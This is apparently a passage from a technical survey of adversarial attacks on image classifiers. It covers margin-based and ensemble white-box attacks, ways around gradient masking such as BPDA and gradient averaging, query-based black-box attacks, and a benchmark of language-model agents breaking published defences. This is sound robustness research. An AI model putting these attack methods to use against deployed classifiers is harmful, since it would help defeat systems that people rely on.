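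They also compared attacks on networks they had hardened by adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With ε at 8/255, this fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. On the hardened MNIST network, with ε at 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On an ordinary MNIST network, FGSM alone was enough to cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

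Later, stronger attacks have supported the conjecture fairly well for these networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group by only three percentage points, from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. PGD had missed far more adversarial examples for many other networks, partly because its step size is fixed and partly because the cross-entropy loss can become so flat at the original image that its gradient is useless.

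### Attacking the margin: Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner addressed this flatness by working with scores instead of probabilities. As the attacker moves from the original image towards the boundary, the target class's score rises fairly steadily, while its probability stays close to zero for most of the way and then climbs steeply. In their experiments, the average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. This makes it hard to balance the loss against perturbation size, because a weight on the loss that suits the start of the search is far too large by the end.

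Their attack for the ℓ2 measure minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation, c is a positive constant and, for a target class t,

g(x′) = max( highest score of any class other than t − score of t, −κ ).

The first term inside the maximum reaches zero on the boundary of the target's region. When κ is zero, moving further into the region does not lower g, so the search then works on making δ smaller. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target class's score exceeds every other class's by κ, which produces higher-confidence adversarial examples.

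The search tends to leave the image unchanged if c is too small, and to cross the boundary farther away than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their tests, they try up to 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each as ½(tanh v + 1) and search over v, which can take any value. Finally, they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding undoes some of the perturbations because they are so small, and in those cases they adjust single pixels until the attack succeeds again.

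The results depended heavily on the objective. On MNIST, with random target classes, the objective based on the difference between scores always succeeded, with an average perturbation length of 3.47. The same difference computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were 25% longer than those from the score-based objective.

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. Gradient descent minimises it poorly because its gradient involves only one pixel at a time, so while the search reduces the change to that pixel, the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise all changes above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% whenever the search gets every change below it. The next table gives their ℓ∞ results for randomly chosen target classes. Each cell contains the success rate and the average size of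 the successful perturbations on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Iterated FGSM | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.010 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

Most of the improvement comes from taking more than one step. The Carlini–Wagner attack clearly outperforms iterated FGSM on ImageNet but only slightly on CIFAR-10, where iterated FGSM found smaller perturbations (0.0078 against 0.0092) when the attacker could pick the easiest target class. The Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage was larger under the ℓ2 measure. Its perturbations for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the average was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

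The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though it never took more than a few minutes per image. It can also find a point on the boundary that is not the closest, so Carlini and Wagner suggest running it from several starting points. The attack also depends on the scale of the scores, even though that scale doesn't affect the boundary. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying every score by an extreme constant could make this attack fail too.

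### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had published many defences that later attacks broke. The original tests had often missed the weaknesses because they used PGD with a badly chosen step size or loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

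The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

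One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another name for scores. For an image that the network still labels correctly, the loss is

DLR = −(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For example, scores of 10, 7 and 2 give a DLR of −3/8. Doubling the scores gives −6/16, which is the same value. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change DLR or move the boundary. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores as targets.

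The third attack, FAB, treats the boundary as locally flat, much as DeepFool does, and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes over up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that move the model's scores towards a misclassification. It is included to detect gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients unhelpful to an attacker without moving the boundary.

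In a comparison of attacks on 43 networks, the loss made more difference than the step size. The best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average of 54.8% of images correctly labelled. APGD reduced this to 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% of images correctly labelled, but the targeted DLR version left none.

Croce and Hein ran their full set of attacks on 49 published networks whose outputs involve no randomness. The attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one network, where the figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks, and more than 30 points for 8 of those. The researchers who built the defences had the same weights and could compute the same gradients, so the difference came from how well each attack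 used them.

### White-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual standard. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, is based on it (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, *Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026). Researchers also still use older attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for instance, includes FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner alongside AutoAttack. Some researchers trim AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which makes its reported accuracies about half a point too high.

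Even the full set of attacks fails on many images against hardened networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) examines ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, which have robust accuracies between 43.2% and 70.7% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Knowing all the weights does not help an attacker when the boundary lies outside the limit. But a failed attack does not prove that the boundary is outside the limit, because the closest adversarial example a search finds gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

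In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) therefore compared attacks with one another. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image they recorded the smallest perturbation any attack found. They then scored each attack by how close it came to these records across all perturbation sizes, with 100% for matching them all. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the two APGD versions scored highest, at about 97.5%. FGSM scored 63%, two implementations of Carlini–Wagner about the same, and DeepFool 47%. Carlini–Wagner scored low partly because its search for c had to fit within the 2,000 passes.

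Under ℓ2, APGD tied at 93% with DDN, an attack that shortens the perturbation when the image is on the wrong side of the boundary and lengthens it otherwise. Nearly all the best attacks use the gradient mainly for its direction, rescaling it so that its length doesn't determine the step size. Most also reduce the step size as they go.

Small programming choices can matter as much as the attack method. Under ℓ1, which measures the sum of pixel changes, APGD scored 91% in its original version and 26% in a widely used library. By default, the library restarted the attack five times and used up the budget before trying smaller perturbations.

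*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares PGD with methods that stay within the limit without projection. Under ℓ∞, a basic Frank–Wolfe step uses the current gradient to find the image that a full sign step from the original would give, then moves part of the way towards it. The result stays within the limit because it lies between two permitted images.

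Scionis and colleagues object to AutoAttack's reliance on a single ε. Changing ε moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. They propose combining several attacks that each search for the smallest perturbation, and dividing a fixed number of passes among them according to how much each improves the result. One run then shows how accuracy falls as ε grows. They tested these combinations on 13 defences they had not used to choose the attacks. Under ℓ2, a combination using 4,000 passes per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences. Under ℓ∞, no combination matched or beat AutoAttack on more than 10.

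## When do the model's gradients mislead the attacker?

Even an attacker who has the model's weights may get gradients that give very little information about where the decision boundary is. Many published defences relied on this effect, called gradient masking, which left the boundary roughly where it was. Standard attacks such as PGD fail against these networks, so they appear robust until someone attacks them in another way.

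### A useless gradient near a close boundary

Suppose the classifier in the two-class example, whose margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, now rounds each coordinate to the nearest tenth before it computes the scores. At (3, 1) the margin is still 8, but changing either coordinate by less than 0.05 leaves the rounded input the same. The margin therefore doesn't change, and its gradient is (0, 0) instead of (3, 4), so FGSM would return (3, 1) unchanged. The gradient is also zero at every other point except where a coordinate's rounded value switches from one tenth to the next, because the margin jumps there and has no gradient.

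Rounding hardly moves the boundary. It shifts each coordinate by at most 0.05, which changes the margin by at most 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.35. The unrounded margin falls by 5 per unit of distance, so the nearest input labelled B is between 1.53 and 1.67 away from (3, 1), compared with 1.6 before. The perturbation that worked against the original classifier, (−0.96, −1.28), still works, because it moves the input to (2.04, −0.28), which rounds to (2.0, −0.3), where the margin is −0.2.

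*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision to run on small devices. An attacker can get around it by making adversarial examples on a full-precision surrogate, whose smooth gradients also point in roughly the right direction for the quantised network.

### What spoils the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three causes of misleading gradients. One is a step in the computation that has no useful derivative, like the rounding above. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each pixel with a row of on/off values. With ten values, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slightly different brightness usually gives the same row.

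Athalye and colleagues also put numerical errors under this heading. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such errors in networks trained on images from paper ballots. These networks were often so confident that they gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and their gradients were then zero too. Multiplying both scores in the original two-class example by 20 has the same effect. The margin at (3, 1) becomes 160, so class B has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero, although the boundary has not moved.

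Randomness can also make gradients misleading. Some defences randomly resize the image or switch off random parts of the network each time the model runs. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, so a step that helps the attacker in one run may not help in another.

Gradients can also vanish or explode in very long computations. Some defences "purify" an image by running it through a network many times before classifying it. Backpropagation through this loop multiplies together the derivatives from all the passes. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth each time falls to about 0.003% of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth each time becomes almost 14,000 times as large.

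These three causes don't account for every case. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks, with no step like rounding or JPEG compression. *Auto-ART* reports that some settings of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, also produce masking, which made the method look more robust than it was.

Randomness doesn't always hide the gradient, either. *A Curious Case* also tested ensembles that use a randomly chosen member network. When the members shared an architecture and were trained in the ordinary way, plain PGD was extremely effective, because the adversarial examples it found worked on every member.

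### Two remedies

For a step with no useful derivative, the attacker can substitute a smooth function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The forward pass runs the real defence, so the attacker sees its true scores, and only the backward pass uses the substitute. Many defences apply a preprocessing step g that changes the image very little, so that g(x) ≈ x. The simplest substitute is then to treat g as if it did nothing, which gives

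∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

In the rounding example, this restores the gradient (3, 4) at (3, 1), and one step of DeepFool changes the label. On a real network each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well worked much worse, and did not work at all against one defence.

For a random defence, the attacker runs the classifier many times on the same image and averages the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of the average score equals the average of the gradients:

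∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random change and E is the average over all such changes. For example, suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that is the same in every run and a random part ten times as long, at right angles to it. A single gradient is then about 84 degrees off, and an attacker who follows it to a flat boundary travels ten times the shortest distance. Averaging 100 runs makes the random part about ten times shorter. The error falls to 45 degrees and the distance to 1.4 times the shortest.

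BPDA often works against very long computations too, since the attacker can skip the purifying loop on the backward pass. The attacker can also search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so that the calculation can omit it.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers. The next table gives accuracy under attack for four of the seven.

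| Defence | Obstacle | Original paper | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | step function | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches or partial pixels (ImageNet) | no derivative, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which purifies the image (CIFAR-10) | vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

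"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defense, dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated the defense by averaging gradients over random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The researchers found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real search is imperfect and disturbed the perturbations. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

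Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. At the same ε, the combination kept an accuracy of 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, which was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the combined network never learned to resist a strong one.

### Warning signs

A white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker with less access can do, and many small steps should work at least as well as one large step. Athalye and colleagues therefore regard the following results as signs of masking:

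- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- An attack that uses only queries or a surrogate beats one that uses the target's gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

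The thermometer encoding paper had already reported one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on another network lowered the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. The rounding example shows how this can happen. Comparing the scores at x₁ = 3 and x₁ = 3.5 shows that the margin rises by 1.5, even though the gradient is zero at both points.

RobustBench lists two more examples for CIFAR-10. The k-Winners-Take-All defence had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.4% when the evaluators restarted AutoAttack's query-based component, Square Attack, 30 times and added one run of APGD. Another network's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when they added adversarial examples made on the network it was built from.

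A more direct check is to replace the gradient with random numbers. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image with a neural network called Hyperprior. The attack performed about as well with random numbers as with Hyperprior's gradient, so the gradient contained almost no useful information.

### Masking in recent defences

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan published a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them together and combines predictions from several layers of the network. When an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image started from a blank picture and aimed for "cat", it produced cat-like features, as attacks on robust networks often do. This seemed to be evidence that the gradients were sound.

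In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and found it covered in spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the defense's random choices. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation's attack found only 60% of these examples.

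Much of the trouble came from CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' predictions. It rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers. Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, made adversarial examples on the altered network and used them against the real one. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, as they strengthened the attack.

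| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. The first version of the evaluators' attack mistakenly measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could be ten times the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures above are from the corrected attack.

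The masking was milder in MeanSparse, another 2024 defence. It modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect, so the gradient through them is zero. On RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, the best MeanSparse network has a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack. APGD with a stand-in gradient lowers this to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the same network without MeanSparse. On the CIFAR-10 table, two more MeanSparse networks fall from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 73.71% and 71.07% of the networks they modify. MeanSparse therefore seems to have added no robustness in any of the three cases.

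### Can AI agents find the way around?

Most defences need an attack fitted to their design, which takes an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could do this work. It used 51 implementations of defences from published research code and 24 from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse. The agent received the code and 1,000 images, and a defence counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy by more than half.

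In the March 2025 version, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercise-style defences but only 13% of the real ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%). Of the 51 real defences, it got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and carried out working FGSM attacks on 13 and working PGD attacks on 11. In one failed attempt, it wrapped the non-differentiable part in code that returned the sum of the pixels as its gradient. When an iterated attack failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the programming library TensorFlow.

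By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Language models have since improved a great deal, so agents can probably break more of both now.

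## What do confidence scores reveal about the boundary?

An attacker who sees a classifier's scores can calculate the margin at any point they query. They can then work out the gradient without the weights by measuring how the margin changes between nearby points. In the two-class example, the margin is 8 at (3, 1), 8.3 at (3.1, 1) and 8.4 at (3, 1.1). The slope is therefore 3 in the first direction and 4 in the second, so the attacker gets the full gradient from three queries.

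Probabilities show the difference between two scores as well as the raw scores do. Softmax turns scores of 13 and 5 into probabilities of 0.999665 and 0.000335, whose natural logarithms also differ by 8.

### One pixel at a time

The slope of the margin f along a direction u is approximately

(f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h,

where h is a small step. This is a finite difference. If h is too large, the slope may change along the way, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference. A full gradient for a 224-by-224 colour image would take 150,529 queries, and the attacker would have to pay this price again at every step of the attack.

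Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, avoided measuring the full gradient by updating a few pixels at a time. Their attack minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective, but estimates the slope for pixel value i as

(f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is a step of length one in that value alone. This takes two queries per value instead of one, but the error shrinks with h² instead of h. The attack picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes, adjusts them and picks again. On CIFAR-10 it changed the label of every test image, with an average perturbation length of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box version.

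ImageNet was much harder. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, so a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries by this method. ZOO therefore searched only for perturbations that it could enlarge from a 32-by-32 grid. With about 384,000 queries per photograph, it succeeded on 88.9% of them, and the perturbations were about three times as long as the white-box attack's. A further attack tried to get one of the failures, a picture of a bagel, labelled "grand piano". It moved to finer grids as the search went on and succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

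### How rough an estimate will do

Most of those queries bought more precision than an attack needs. By the same reasoning as for the √(d/m) law, the best estimate from the slopes along k random directions has a cosine with the true gradient of about

√(k/d).

For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.18, which means the estimate is 80 degrees off. Moving along it still crosses a flat boundary after 5.5 times the shortest distance, compared with about 55 times for a typical random direction. For Inception v3, 100 directions give a cosine of only 0.019.

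Whether this is enough depends on ε. If a flat boundary is at a distance r, the attacker needs a cosine of at least r/ε, and so about

k = d(r/ε)²

slopes. With r at 0.32, the Carlini–Wagner attack's average on ImageNet, and ε at 5 under the ℓ2 measure, the formula gives about 1,100 slopes for Inception v3, or 0.4% of the full gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, tested three score-based attacks on this network at this limit. On the photographs where they succeeded, the attacks averaged between 651 and 1,486 queries. The formula ignores curvature and the large differences between photographs, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

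The attacker can also spread the queries over several steps. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image takes ten steps of equal length, each based on 100 new directions. The parts of the steps that lie along the gradient add up, while the errors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The total has a cosine of 0.50 with the gradient, close to the 0.57 from a single estimate with 1,000 directions. The attacker can also adjust later steps if the gradient changes direction.

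Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how much gradient error an ℓ∞ attack tolerates. They took the true gradient of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and chose the other signs at random. One FGSM step with ε at 0.05 still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of photographs. The random signs mostly cancel, so the step has roughly the same effect as an FGSM step with every sign correct and ε at 0.01.

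### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is a simple way to combine random measurements. Ilyas and colleagues used it for their attack on Inception v3 with all the probabilities visible. The estimate is

ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where F is the probability of the target class, σ sets the distance of the test points, and u₁ to uₙ are random directions. Each bracket, divided by 2σ, is the slope along one direction. The formula multiplies every direction by its slope and averages the results.

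In the two-class example, the margin's slope is 7 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives 7 × (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (6, 8), which points exactly along the gradient (3, 4). The match is exact here because there are as many directions as dimensions and the directions are at right angles.

The attack then takes PGD steps using the signs of ĝ. It made the classifier assign a randomly chosen class to 99.2% of photographs, and reportedly needs a hundredth to a thousandth as many queries as earlier gradient-estimation methods such as ZOO. NES also works against some defences that mask gradients, such as rounding, because its test points can lie further apart than the rounding steps.

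### The limit without prior knowledge

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry asked whether any other way of combining the measurements could do better. Let g be the gradient, let the rows of a matrix A be the k directions, and let y be the list of measured slopes. Then Ag = y, which is k equations in d unknowns. When k is smaller than d, infinitely many gradients fit. The least-squares method picks the shortest of them,

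ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y,

which is the projection of g onto the subspace that the measured directions span.

Least squares is optimal in two senses. If there are enough measurements to determine g but they contain Gaussian noise, least squares attains the Cramér–Rao bound, the lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. If k is far below d, least squares has the smallest expected error of all estimates that fit the measurements exactly, according to an older result that the paper cites. This is because the measurements contain no information about the part of g at right angles to all of them. If g is equally likely to point anywhere, any guess about that part is as likely to point away from the true value as toward it.

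NES computes Aᵀy and leaves out the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. Random directions in a large space are almost at right angles, so with suitable scaling AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the factor has little effect. The paper's formal bound on the difference is too loose to establish this. For d = 300,000 and k = 100, it allows the two estimates' inner products with g to differ by 1.25‖g‖², whereas the least-squares inner product averages ‖g‖²/3,000. But for these values of d and k, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ typically lie within about 4% of 1, so the two inner products should agree to within about 4%.

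### Two facts about real gradients

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry beat least squares by using two regularities in real gradients. One is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Successive gradients along the path of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. An attacker with a good estimate from the last step therefore already knows far more about the current gradient than 100 new random directions could reveal.

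Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so averaging the gradient over square tiles leaves its direction fairly similar, even when the tiles are large. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of 36. With the same number of queries, the attacker's estimate then has a cosine with the tiled gradient six times as high as a pixel-by-pixel estimate would have with the true gradient. The attacker therefore gains as long as the cosine between the tiled and true gradients is above 1/6.

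Their attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient. In each round it picks a random tiled direction u and updates the guess:

v ← v + c · [L(x + η(v + ζu)) − L(x + η(v − ζu))] / (ηζ) · u.

L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and c, η and ζ are constants. If adding some of u to the guess v raises the loss more than subtracting it does, v turns towards u. The attacker then changes the image by a step based on v. Each round takes two queries, whereas NES, as they tuned it for the ℓ∞ limit, used 100 per step. The method comes from bandit optimisation, the study of choices where one learns only the payoff of the option taken, as a gambler does at a row of slot machines.

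The next table gives their results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞: average queries | ℓ∞: failures | ℓ2: average queries | ℓ2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, previous gradient only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandits, previous gradient and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

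These averages understate the improvement because the bandit attack also succeeded on harder photographs. On the photographs where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged only 703 queries under ℓ∞ and 999 under ℓ2. On VGG-16 under ℓ2, however, with settings tuned for Inception v3, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of photographs, compared with 11.6% for NES.

### Keeping whatever lowers the margin

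Other attacks skip the estimate and try changes directly. SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) picks a direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, such as single pixels. It adds a small step in that direction, or subtracts it if adding does not help, and keeps whichever change moves the scores toward the attacker's goal. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, call it surprising that such a simple method beat several more complex ones.

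SimBA learns only the sign of each slope and moves the same distance along every direction it tries. If the slopes follow a bell curve, k such steps together have a cosine of about 0.8√(k/d) with the gradient, so ignoring the sizes of the slopes reduces the alignment by only about a fifth. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA is limited by its small steps and by its inability to undo a bad one, since all later steps are at right angles to it.

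SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. It changes every pixel value by +ε or −ε, flips the signs of a large block, and keeps the flip if the scores move closer to a misclassification. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. Each flip takes one query.

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, also keeps every pixel at the limit but chooses its blocks at random. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign for every colour. At each step, it picks a random square, sets the perturbation for each colour within it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the margin falls. On a 224-by-224 image, the squares start at 50 pixels across and shrink to 3 over 10,000 queries.

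Square perturbations suit convolutional networks because the first layer of these networks slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A perturbation can change that sum by at most ε times the total absolute weight on the altered pixels, so the largest possible change occurs when it covers the whole filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of altered pixels, a square or near-square contains the most complete filter positions. With 36 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none.

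This argument covers only the first layer and gives an upper limit on the effect, but experiments support it. On ResNet-50, with ε at 0.05, attacks took an average of 401 queries when they changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 with squares of independent signs, 93 with rectangles of one sign per colour, and 73 with squares of one sign per colour. The similarity of neighbouring slopes probably helps too, because a patch of one sign pushes many pixels in a useful direction at once.

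On VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. The stripes are random, but not in the way the √(d/m) law assumes, because Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the pattern after finding that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to it. General knowledge of how convolutional networks behave thus replaced most of the measurements of VGG-16 itself.

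Large changes also make Square Attack useful against gradient masking. Mądry's group had hardened an MNIST network against ℓ∞ perturbations. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, the network still classified 36.0% of digits correctly after PGD with 100 restarts, but only 2.4% after one run of Square Attack. Accuracy stayed higher after other score-based attacks, at 32.4% for the bandit method and 75.8% for SimBA.

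### Adding another model's gradient

An attacker who owns a similar classifier, or surrogate, can also use its gradient as prior knowledge. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) tried steps along the surrogate's gradient and, as in SimBA, used the target's scores to accept or reject them. When no such step helped, they tried random mixtures of the gradients of the surrogate's 1,000 class scores, which confined the search to 1,000 dimensions.

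With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, the attack took a median of 6 queries and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Without the random mixtures, the success rate fell to 58.6%. On Inception v3, the attack took a median of 18 queries and succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% without the mixtures.

The perturbation limit was large. For Inception v3 it was 16.4 under ℓ2, about 50 times the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation. If the boundary were flat and at that average distance, a perturbation at the limit would cross it even in a direction nearly 89 degrees off the true gradient. The low query counts therefore do not show that the two networks' gradients agree closely.

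The scores can also improve the surrogate. When the attack moves from x to x′, the logarithm of the target's probability changes by approximately the inner product of its gradient with x′ − x. Yang and colleagues train the surrogate to reproduce these changes. In the tests by Lord and colleagues, training the surrogate this way on 1,000 other photographs cut the median number of queries on Inception v3 from 59 to 27.

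### When only the white-box attack succeeds

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and 30 that rely on surrogate models. Among the score-based attacks, those that also used a surrogate performed best. Among those that didn't, Square Attack was the best random search method, and SignHunter was the best of the methods that the benchmark classes as gradient estimation.

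Some photographs resisted all the query-based attacks or required very many queries. To find out why, the researchers drew two-dimensional slices of the input space of ResNet-50. The difficult photographs were far from the boundary, while the easy ones were close to it or surrounded by small regions of other classes. A slice shows only two of the thousands of directions in which the boundary might be close, but the finding agrees with the formula k = d(r/ε)². For a query-based attacker, though not for a white-box one, doubling the distance to the boundary quadruples the number of slopes needed.

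As a result, only the white-box attacker can push some photographs across the boundary. With 10,000 queries, an attacker using NES can measure 5,000 slopes. On Inception v3 with ε at 5, that is enough to cross a flat boundary up to 0.68 away, while an attacker with the exact gradient can cross one up to 5 away.

Zheng and colleagues also plotted the paths of PGD and NES on easy, medium and hard photographs. The NES paths were smooth but imprecise, while the PGD paths turned and looped near the boundary as the attack corrected its course. The researchers conclude that PGD succeeds more often because it computes the direction that NES has to estimate. The plots use t-SNE, which distorts distances when drawing high-dimensional data, so they illustrate this explanation without really testing it.

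In the benchmark, newer architectures also tended to take more queries per success. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and their boundaries looked smoother and less fragmented in the slices.

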